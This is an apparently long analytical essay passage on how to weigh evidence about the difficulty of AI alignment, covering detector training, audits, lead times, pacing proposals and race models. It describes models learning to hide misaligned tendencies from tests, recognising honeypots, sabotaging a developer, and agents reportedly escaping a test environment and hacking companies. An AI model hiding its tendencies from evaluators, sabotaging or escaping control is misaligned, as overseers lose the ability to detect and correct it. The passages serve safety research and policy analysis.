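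In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) builds a theory on this ambiguity. A solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, each either valid or flawed, and valid approaches succeed more slowly on hard problems. In one of Wu's examples, a new approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and a valid approach succeeds half as fast if the problem is hard. If the solver works only on the first approach, without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 60% after about the average time a valid approach takes to solve a hard problem. After three times as long, it falls back to 53%, because the approach is by then probably flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about how hard the problem is.

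Wu finds that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would never return to an abandoned approach. When the difficulty is unknown, the failure of a second approach suggests that the problem is hard, so the first approach's failure counts less against it. If hard problems are insoluble, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying.

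### From easy techniques to hard ones

Anthropic's strategy depends on learning from failure in this way. In the discussion under its 2023 statement, an Anthropic researcher described starting with the "dumbest" technique, giving a model written instructions, then moving on to fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and increasingly sophisticated techniques. The researcher thought this was the lowest-effort way to improve the odds if alignment is fairly easy, perhaps from a 20% chance of success to 30%. Simple techniques also provide a baseline for later ones. In many pessimistic scenarios, simple techniques appear to work and then fail, so researchers need to have them before they can study how that happens.

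But if simple techniques appear to work even in the worst scenarios, their failure doesn't reliably show that the problem is insoluble. Suppose each unit of effort has a one-half chance of producing a real success if the problem is soluble, and the same chance of producing an apparent success if it is insoluble. Then neither success nor failure is evidence of whether the problem is soluble, and the probability that it is insoluble stays at 0.2. Anthropic had warned that a hard world might look like an easy one. It thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

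For visible failure to be good evidence that alignment can't be solved, the failed approaches must have been varied, people must have had reason to expect one of them to work, and a real success must be distinguishable from a false one. Anthropic did not say how it would check these conditions.

Steady progress up the ladder can also mislead if a single missing piece blocks the later steps. Suppose the first four steps took 1, 2, 4 and 8 researcher-years. One person expects the fifth to take 16, and another expects 16,000. They made the same predictions about the first four steps, so the record favours neither. It supports the optimist only if there is independent reason to think difficulty rises smoothly.

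The evidence on smoothness is mixed. A critic in the same discussion cited an Anthropic paper in which models went from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so 80% of the time after a slight increase in size. Anthropic replied that abrupt changes like this tend to happen over roughly tenfold increases in computing power, though it would not rule out much faster ones. These are changes in ability, and alignment might become harder more smoothly or more abruptly than abilities improve.

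Researchers could look for jumps directly. The Anthropic researcher suggests deliberately supervising weak models badly and seeing when misalignment develops as model size and supervision quality vary. This is similar to the earlier proposal to track how much feedback models need. If the point at which misalignment develops moves erratically as models grow, people would know not to trust their rate of progress.

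### When progress spoils the evidence

Making progress can conflict with gathering evidence. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* simulated trials with 75 patients. The designs meant to cure the most patients during the trial gave most of them the treatment that seemed better, and usually identified the right one. But they had less than a 30% chance of showing the difference with statistical significance, and trials with fixed randomisation always had a better chance. Similarly, a company that moves all its researchers to the most promising method might be right about which method is best but lack the evidence to convince anyone else.

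A worse problem in alignment is that a model can adapt to the measurement. Suppose 20 of every 100 newly trained models have a bad tendency, and a test catches 16 of them. The developer can discard those 16 or train them until they pass. Suppose this training removes the tendency in 8 of them and only teaches the other 8 to hide it.

| | Models kept | Models with the tendency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
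| Discard the models that fail | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| Train them until they pass | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Training reduced the number of bad models from 20 to 12, which is real progress. But in 8 of those 12, it removed the visible sign without removing the cause. The test used to catch 80% of the bad models and now catches none of those that remain, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the problem had been easy to solve.

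*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares the two policies to two ways Bob could look for a French speaker. If he asks strangers without warning to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks the language. If he first puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for translating a particular phrase, people who speak no French will look it up.

The post also considers an objection to relying on discarding. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Discarding is also expensive, because every discarded model requires another training run.

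*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers rarely face a clean choice between training on a measure of alignment and keeping it for testing, since ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are better kept for testing. Developers can measure alignment only with tests they have kept out of training, so they have to decide how many to train on. The remaining tests are less informative if they resemble the ones used in training. Researchers could check this by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the other detectors become at catching the bad behaviour that remains.

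Developers can also spoil a test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is about training against a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Penalising what appears in the chain of thought makes it much less useful for monitoring. Similarly, training a model on examples that resemble honeypots, which are tests that tempt it to misbehave, might teach it to recognise tests.

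Evidence can also overstate misalignment. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned if they try hard enough. A demonstration of bad behaviour is therefore difficult to interpret unless researchers also report how hard they searched for it.

Scores that measure progress are especially easy to mistake for evidence about difficulty. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating privacy. Its paper *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports the results as the "percentage of safety gap closed", meaning how far a model moved towards a perfect score. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a large gain is weak evidence that alignment is easy, because Claude was trying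 to raise scores on those same benchmarks.

A genuine success can also mislead if it took a great deal of effort. Suppose a small effort to remove a fault succeeds with probability 0.9 in a world where alignment is easy and 0.2 in one where it is hard, while a very large effort succeeds with probability 0.99 and 0.8. Success is then 4.5 times as probable in the easy world after the small effort, but only about 1.2 times as probable after the large one. Failure is stronger evidence after the large effort, when it is 20 times as probable in the hard world, compared with 8 times after the small one. The good behaviour of current models is therefore weaker evidence that alignment is easy if developers worked very hard to achieve it, and outsiders seldom know how hard they worked.

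### Evidence with little direct progress

Some research is worth doing almost entirely for the evidence it produces. Building model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied, does not directly make any product safer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise in which teams audited a model with a hidden objective. The researchers checked that the flawed model also did other things it believed the automatic raters would reward. Without this check, a team that found no hidden objective might have been right that there was none.

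Such work shows how far people can trust their tests. *calibrating alignment evals* notes that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends heavily on what share of problems the test catches. If there are no false alarms, a 3% failure rate implies that about 5% of cases are bad when the test catches 60% of them, and about 3% when it catches 99%. To learn which figure is right, researchers have to run the test on cases they already know are bad.

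Anthropic's argument that Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company rested partly on audits before release, which had not found them doing so. Its researchers tested these audits by training models to sabotage Anthropic and checking whether the audits would detect them. They reported in January 2026 that the audits can catch an overt saboteur. This somewhat supports Anthropic's argument, but a model that hid its intentions would be much harder to catch.

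A project like this can be worth funding even if it makes no progress. Suppose it shows the funder in the three-world example how to cut the test's false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The test's value then rises from 0.59 points to 0.79, which would justify spending up to about 3% of the budget on the project.

### Learning from frontier models

Besides progress and evidence, research on the most advanced models can produce more capable AI. Anthropic argues that safety research needs these "frontier" models, partly because some dangers may appear only in them. It also says that methods such as Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how the methods change as models grow. Anthropic builds its own models because it considers access to another company's model insufficient for interpretability or training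 experiments. It acknowledges a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

Even research that seems purely about safety can add to capabilities. A commenter on the 2023 statement cited Hyena, a Stanford group's language model design that takes much less computation to train than the standard one. Its designers credited interpretability research as an inspiration. Anthropic replied that it does not assume any area of research is safe to publish, and that it weighs the benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration case by case.

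The critics worried most about competition. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release it until other public models had come closer to matching it. Some commenters praised this restraint. Another guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Even if that guess is wrong, a company can speed up its rivals without releasing anything, because rivals who learn that something is possible can copy it more easily.

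Anthropic wants to study larger models because it expects them to surprise people, but one critic objected that a surprise from a very capable model could be the disaster that the research is meant to prevent. The critic proposed that Anthropic stop building larger models and first try to explain how new abilities had appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The critic argued that if researchers could not predict harmless changes in existing models, there was little reason to trust them with dangerous ones. In 2026, a commenter called the proposal a missed opportunity, since the next gains in ability will be much harder to define and measure than gains in arithmetic.

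The dispute is hard to settle because the harm from acceleration depends on how hard alignment is, which is what the research is meant to discover. Building frontier models sooner does little damage if alignment is easy, but each step brings catastrophe closer if it is nearly impossible. An Anthropic researcher described the company's collective view as close to a uniform spread over the possibilities, and said that a one-in-three chance of a pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. The critic replied that a company this uncertain can answer any argument against building larger models by pointing to a scenario in which building them is safe. Another commenter noted that if several developers estimate the difficulty with some error, the most optimistic one will see the strongest case for going ahead, even if the average estimate is a reason to stop.

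In the three-world example, a test on weaker models is worth 0.17 points if half the hard worlds show no warning signs in those models. If testing frontier models restores the test's full value of 0.59 points, access to the frontier adds 0.42 points, and the research does net harm if it raises the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Nobody has measured the benefit of frontier access or the added risk for a real company.

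Studying an existing model adds much less to competition than training a new one, and could provide most of the same evidence. Anthropic's argument therefore supports giving safety researchers deep access to existing models more strongly than it supports building ever more advanced ones.

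## When the information comes too late

Evidence from frontier models may come too late for anyone to act on it. If a funder learns that alignment is hard only a month before someone builds superintelligence, there is hardly any decision left to make. The value of the evidence therefore depends on when it arrives and how quickly people can respond.

### Lead times

An option's lead time is the time between deciding to use it and its first effect. Evidence can inform that decision only if it arrives at least that long before the danger.

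Companies can respond fastest. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Technical research can also expand quickly if skilled people are already available. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards within a few months, and was moving more than 100 others in November 2026. Training new researchers is much slower. A doctorate often takes about five years, and a new researcher may need years more to find anything useful.

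Passing a law usually takes one to several years. California's SB 53, on the safety of the most advanced models, was introduced in January 2025 and first took effect about a year later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes political institutions as very slow and notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law as slow as the AI Act would have taken most of that time to come into force.

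An international halt is slower still, because governments have to negotiate it, ratify it and find ways to check for cheating. Scientific American reports that when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union began those talks in 1981, signed a treaty in 1987 and finished destroying the missiles in 1991. Their inspectors could count missiles, which are much harder to hide than research on algorithms.

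Frightened governments can move faster than this. Carlsmith cites an example from Yudkowsky and Soares: the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. But if only decisive evidence would frighten governments enough, they won't hurry until it arrives.

In the three-world example, perfect information loses its value in steps as options close:

| What the funder can still do when the answer arrives | Expected payoff | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
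|---|---|---|---|
| Research, governance or pause advocacy | 7.2 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| Research or governance | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Research only | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Once nobody can arrange a pause, governance is the best response if alignment is hard. The funder will carry on with research however hard alignment is once it is too late for governance as well.

Preparing so that a pause stays possible is therefore worth up to 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8 points. The funder could spend about 11% of the budget on it before it stopped being worthwhile. If the funder will have only the imperfect test, preparation is worth 0.34 points. If no evidence will ever come, it is worth nothing, because this funder would stay with research anyway. Evidence and preparation are each worth more when the other is available.

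The full 0.8 also assumes that the answer arrives in the period when preparation makes the difference. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away, a pause takes three years to arrange, governance takes eighteen months, and the answer is equally likely to arrive at any time during the four years. The answer then has a 25% chance of arriving in time for both and a 37.5% chance of arriving in time for governance but not a pause, so it is worth 0.76 points on average. If preparation cuts the time needed to arrange a pause to eighteen months, the average rises by 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3 points.

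### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land when people will later learn more about its value in its natural state. The owner can build next year on land left wild this year, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that someone who replaces the uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too readily. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

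Suppose building earns 10 in each of two periods. The wild land is worth 8 in the first period, and in the second it will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. Building now earns 20. An owner who waits one period without learning anything should then build, for a total of 8 + 10 = 18, so building now looks better. But an owner who will learn the land's value before the second period can build if it is 0 and preserve the land if it is 18:

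8 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 22

Waiting is now the better choice. The extra 4 points are the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. The owner does not dislike risk and waits only because the information will be useful.

This looks like a strong argument for restraint with AI, since governments can lift a halt but nobody could reverse a takeover. But a halt might also have lasting effects if, for example, the coalition enforcing it never gave up its power. When both choices could permanently close off options, the theory doesn't automatically favour the one that looks more cautious, and people have to compare what each would close off.

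*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Larry Epstein, 1980) shows that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to take more precautions in the meantime. Let J(x, π) be the best payoff someone can get later if they put in effort x now and hold beliefs π when they next choose. Better information spreads out the beliefs they might come to hold, without changing the average belief. If the benefit of a little more effort now, ∂J/∂x, is a convex function of π (one that curves upwards), this spreading raises the average benefit, so they should put in more effort now. If it is concave, they should put in less.

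Expecting to learn how hard alignment is raises present effort on preparing for a pause, because that preparation is worth nothing without the news. It lowers present effort on precautions that people can also take later. Suppose a safeguard costs a funder 1 point now and saves 10 points if alignment is hard, which has a probability of 0.2. Buying it now gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point on average. If the funder will learn the answer first and can still buy the safeguard at double the price, waiting gains 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 points. If the answer might come too late, waiting is better only if the chance of hearing in time is above about 63%.

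### Learning while the technology spreads

Two economic models apply these ideas to AI and reach different conclusions about delay. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023; journal version 2024), model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology might bring a disaster, after which it does more harm than good. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

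In the simplest version, society should switch a sector to the new technology when:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is this year's chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

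Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 quiet years the probability of disaster has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. With the old technology growing at 2% a year and a discount rate of 4%, the formula gives roughly these dates:

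| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half the sectors have switched | 35 years | 48 years |
| All sectors have switched | 43 years | 59 years |

Adoption is slow and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, a better technology takes longer to spread everywhere, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. Also, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, they lose little from a short delay.

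These results depend on the assumption that learning takes time but does not require anyone to use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a society that does not adopt AI cannot learn whether it is harmful.

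The two assumptions can lead to opposite advice. Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 1 in each period, but costs 3 in each if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Suppose also that a laboratory would find harm half the time if there is any. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

| Probability that AI is harmful | Can society undo adoption? | If it can't learn | If it learns by doing | If it learns in the lab |
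|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35% | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | No | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | No | 0% | 46% | 0% |

An optimist who can't undo AI adoption should slow down in order to learn, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. But a mild pessimist who learns by doing should adopt more than they otherwise would, because using AI is the only way to find out whether it is safe. If adoption is reversible, the pessimist should adopt AI everywhere at once.

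The dispute is therefore mainly about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning, but leave that possibility for later work. Gans accepts that laboratories can find some harms, but expects them to be bad at finding harms that depend on how people respond, as with AI in schools or on social media. Alignment fits neither assumption neatly. Researchers can study a misaligned model in the lab without releasing it, but some of the relevant evidence may not exist until someone builds a more capable model.

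Both models assume that society survives the harm and can use what it learned, which may not be true of a one-off catastrophe. Gans's pessimist adopts AI everywhere because society can withdraw it in the second period, but nobody could do so after an AI takeover. In that case, learning by doing is useful only if smaller failures come first and people recognise them.

Quiet years may also be less reassuring than Acemoglu and Lensman assume. In their model, a coming disaster is equally likely to strike in any year. If it can instead happen only once AI passes some level of ability, the years before that are no evidence of safety, and after 20 of them the probability that a disaster is coming is still 20% instead of 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, which they acknowledge may not work for existential risk. Both models are also about slowing the spread of AI through the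 economy, which wouldn't stop a system from causing a catastrophe from inside the company that built it.

### Acting early or acting late

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

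*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one reason to wait before slowing down AI development is that researchers learn more from better models. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

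If the world can sustain a halt for only a few years, halting too soon would waste that time. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most, and should come once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Even if the risk starts at 99%, he argues, the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay.

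Early rules can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. A similar decline in AI innovation could deprive people of useful products, although someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome it.

The strongest argument against waiting for more evidence is that the options narrow in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues that there is much less room for restraint once developers have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. Decisive evidence may also never come, since in some scenarios where alignment is hard, it looks easy until very late, and the first strong evidence might be a disaster.

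In the three-world example, the funder faces the dilemma only if the test raises a flag. Otherwise the funder continues with research and loses nothing by waiting for better information. After a flag, switching to pause advocacy immediately is worth 5.73 points. Waiting for perfect information is worth 7.64 points if it arrives in time for every option, and 3.05 if it arrives too late for anything but research. The funder should therefore wait only if the chance of the information arriving in time is above about 58%. If late information would still leave time for governance, the threshold falls to 25%.

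This calculation treats the switch as final. A funder who could return to research after good news would have less reason to wait. So the case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when a measure is easy to reverse, and weakest when it would be hard to repeal or would use up limited political support.

### Commitments triggered by tests

People can also shorten lead times by deciding in advance what they will do. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. Developers can commit to adopt specific safeguards if new evidence of risk emerges, or governments can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

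Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains how the first of these works. A developer names a dangerous capability, called a tripwire, and promises to delay development or deployment if a model has that capability and certain safeguards are not in place. Karnofsky's tripwires include the ability to help a non-expert produce and release a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks of this sort. Karnofsky thought it better to publish rough commitments than to wait for thorough research, because the research could take years and the risks might become harder to prevent in the meantime.

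A tripwire detects what a model can do, which isn't evidence of how hard alignment is. This is partly an advantage, because a developer can act on it without settling that question first. But it also requires the same burdensome safeguards whether alignment is easy or hard.

The test has to detect a dangerous capability early enough to leave time to build the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take a year to build and the capability doubles every six months. The developer should then start work when a model reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. But in November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the capability starts doubling every three months, the same threshold gives only six months' warning, and it gives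 none if the capability jumps from below a quarter to the dangerous level in one generation of models.

In case progress is rapid, Karnofsky suggests a backstop he calls a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that people could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model passes, no practical test could show that it lacks the dangerous capability, so the developer should assume the model may have it. This rule is sensible, but a test that takes many months to set up would use up much of the warning time.

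According to Constantin, Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Weeks later, it announced a delay to its next model and a short waiting period before using new models for AI research. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, which suggests that the company was still working out its response after crossing the threshold.

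### Building the brakes

Carlsmith wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" so that they can restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows they need to. Much of this work could begin before anyone agrees to stop. Advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that relies on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so governments could prepare to track chips and inspect large data centres. Countries could even agree to build data centres where rivals could attack them if an agreement broke down.

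Carlsmith also wants restrictions on AI development to include a way for development to resume. He imagines standards that apply at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Because delay has its own risks, he argues against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before lifting restrictions.

Such preparation may make a halt easier to agree on as well as quicker to enforce. Carlsmith gives a simple example in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The first country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if both go slowly. If it expects its rival to race, it therefore has reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to go slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh any advantage from winning.

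Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better to race whatever the other did. In a stag hunt, reliable inspections, which countries can develop in advance, could be enough to make both sides slow down. Carlsmith warns that this may not work if one country's leaders don't believe in the risk.

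In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Having a text ready saves some drafting time, but governments would still have to negotiate over it and build the means to verify compliance.

AI company employees asked for similar preparations in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. As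 thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes, they wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In the three-world example, this is a request to pay for the preparation worth up to 0.8 points. Under gradual progress, that could be a very good use of money, because a year or two of warning would be enough if the tools for slowing or stopping AI development already existed, but not if governments had to start from nothing. Under sudden progress, the tools would help only if someone used them before the decisive evidence arrived. The request doesn't specify what evidence should be enough, so governments could finish building the tools and still disagree about when to use them.

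Companies might be able to agree on a slowdown before governments do. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to set up a pacing framework immediately. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### A waiting period between models

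Amodei's most specific proposal is an automatic delay, which wouldn't require anyone to prove that something is wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a US law that would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. According to the details quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

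Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Amodei thinks a six-week delay is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

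Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days each would add about 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, provided little progress happens during the waits. It would be enough time to pass some laws, but not for negotiations as long as those over missiles.

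If progress is gradual, the proposal has an advantage over a single pause. Evaluators would get two or three months with each new model before it helped to build the next, and the agency could extend the wait if they found something alarming. The agency could respond almost immediately because the law would already be in place. Decisive evidence could arrive in time if testing could reveal it.

The law would take time to pass, though. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, a law that took a year to pass could come too late to address that danger, leaving only voluntary measures like Anthropic's in place.

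Sudden progress is a harder case. If a new model is far more capable than the last, the wait could be extremely valuable because it might stop the model from immediately building an even more capable one. But evaluators would have only a few months to understand a model unlike any they had tested. The wait also restricts only the model's use in AI research, so it would do little to stop a model that could already take over.

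## When finding out does harm

Evidence about how hard alignment is can do harm even if it is true, free and early. Good's theorem rules this out only for a single decision maker, but several companies and governments are shaping advanced AI, and each reacts to what the others know. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) proved that in almost any game, some small change would give a player better information and leave that player worse off, unless one restricts which changes are possible.

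### Two developers

Suppose two developers are building the same kind of system, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. There is no risk if both are careful, but if either rushes, the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 0.2 in an easy world and 0.6 in a hard one. The numbers are invented, and the game leaves out intermediate worlds for simplicity.

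If a developer's rival is careful, the developer can be careful too and get a value of 1 for certain. If it rushes instead, its expected value is 1.5 times the probability of survival, so it gains by rushing when that probability is above two-thirds.

| What both developers know | Chance of survival if anyone rushes | Payoff from rushing alone | What they do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
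| The world is easy | 0.8 | 1.2 | Both rush | 0.8 |
| The world is hard | 0.4 | 0.6 | Both are careful | 1 |
| Easy and hard are equally likely | 0.6 | 0.9 | Both are careful | 1 |
| A hard world has probability 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.08 | Both rush | 0.72 |

When alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, both developers stay careful and each gets a payoff of 1. Suppose a laboratory then publishes which it is. If alignment is hard, nothing changes. If it is easy, each developer could do better by rushing alone, so both rush and each gets 0.8. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.9, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10%.

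The same announcement helps if the probability of a hard world is only 0.2. Without it, both developers rush and get 0.72 each. With it, they rush only in the easy world, which raises their average payoff to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 each and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 28% to 16%. In general, if p is the probability of a hard world, the announcement raises each developer's average payoff by 0.6 × p when p is below one-third and lowers it by 0.2 × (1 − p) when p is above one-third.

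When the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, ignorance helps because developers have to make one choice for both, and fear of the hard world keeps them careful in the easy one too. Once they know that alignment is easy, they lose that fear. *Relational Communication* (2019) describes the same mechanism in a model of a continuing relationship, where public information prevents people's incentives from being pooled across states of the world.

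These results assume that the developers settle on mutual care whenever neither would gain by rushing alone. This is optimistic, because in this game a developer whose rival rushes always does better to rush too. Suppose instead that each developer thinks the other is equally likely to rush or be careful. At even odds, being careful is worth 0.65 and rushing 0.75, so both rush and get 0.6 each. If they learn the answer, they are careful in the hard world and rush only in the easy one, for an average of 0.9 each. The announcement therefore gains each developer 0.3, whereas under the earlier assumption it lost each of them 0.1.

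So the news does harm in this game only if it breaks up existing restraint, and in 2026 there is little restraint to break up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world. Both companies nevertheless went on to train more capable models. The real situation is therefore probably closer to the cases in which the news helps, though this would change if developers agreed to slow down.

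### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses the related question of whether a race to build AI becomes more dangerous when the competitors know how capable they are. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

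If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team happens to be weak. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
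|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The safest condition is for no one to know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private only if enmity is fairly low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended this model to races between two states in which luck also matters. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability:

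P(first state wins) = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

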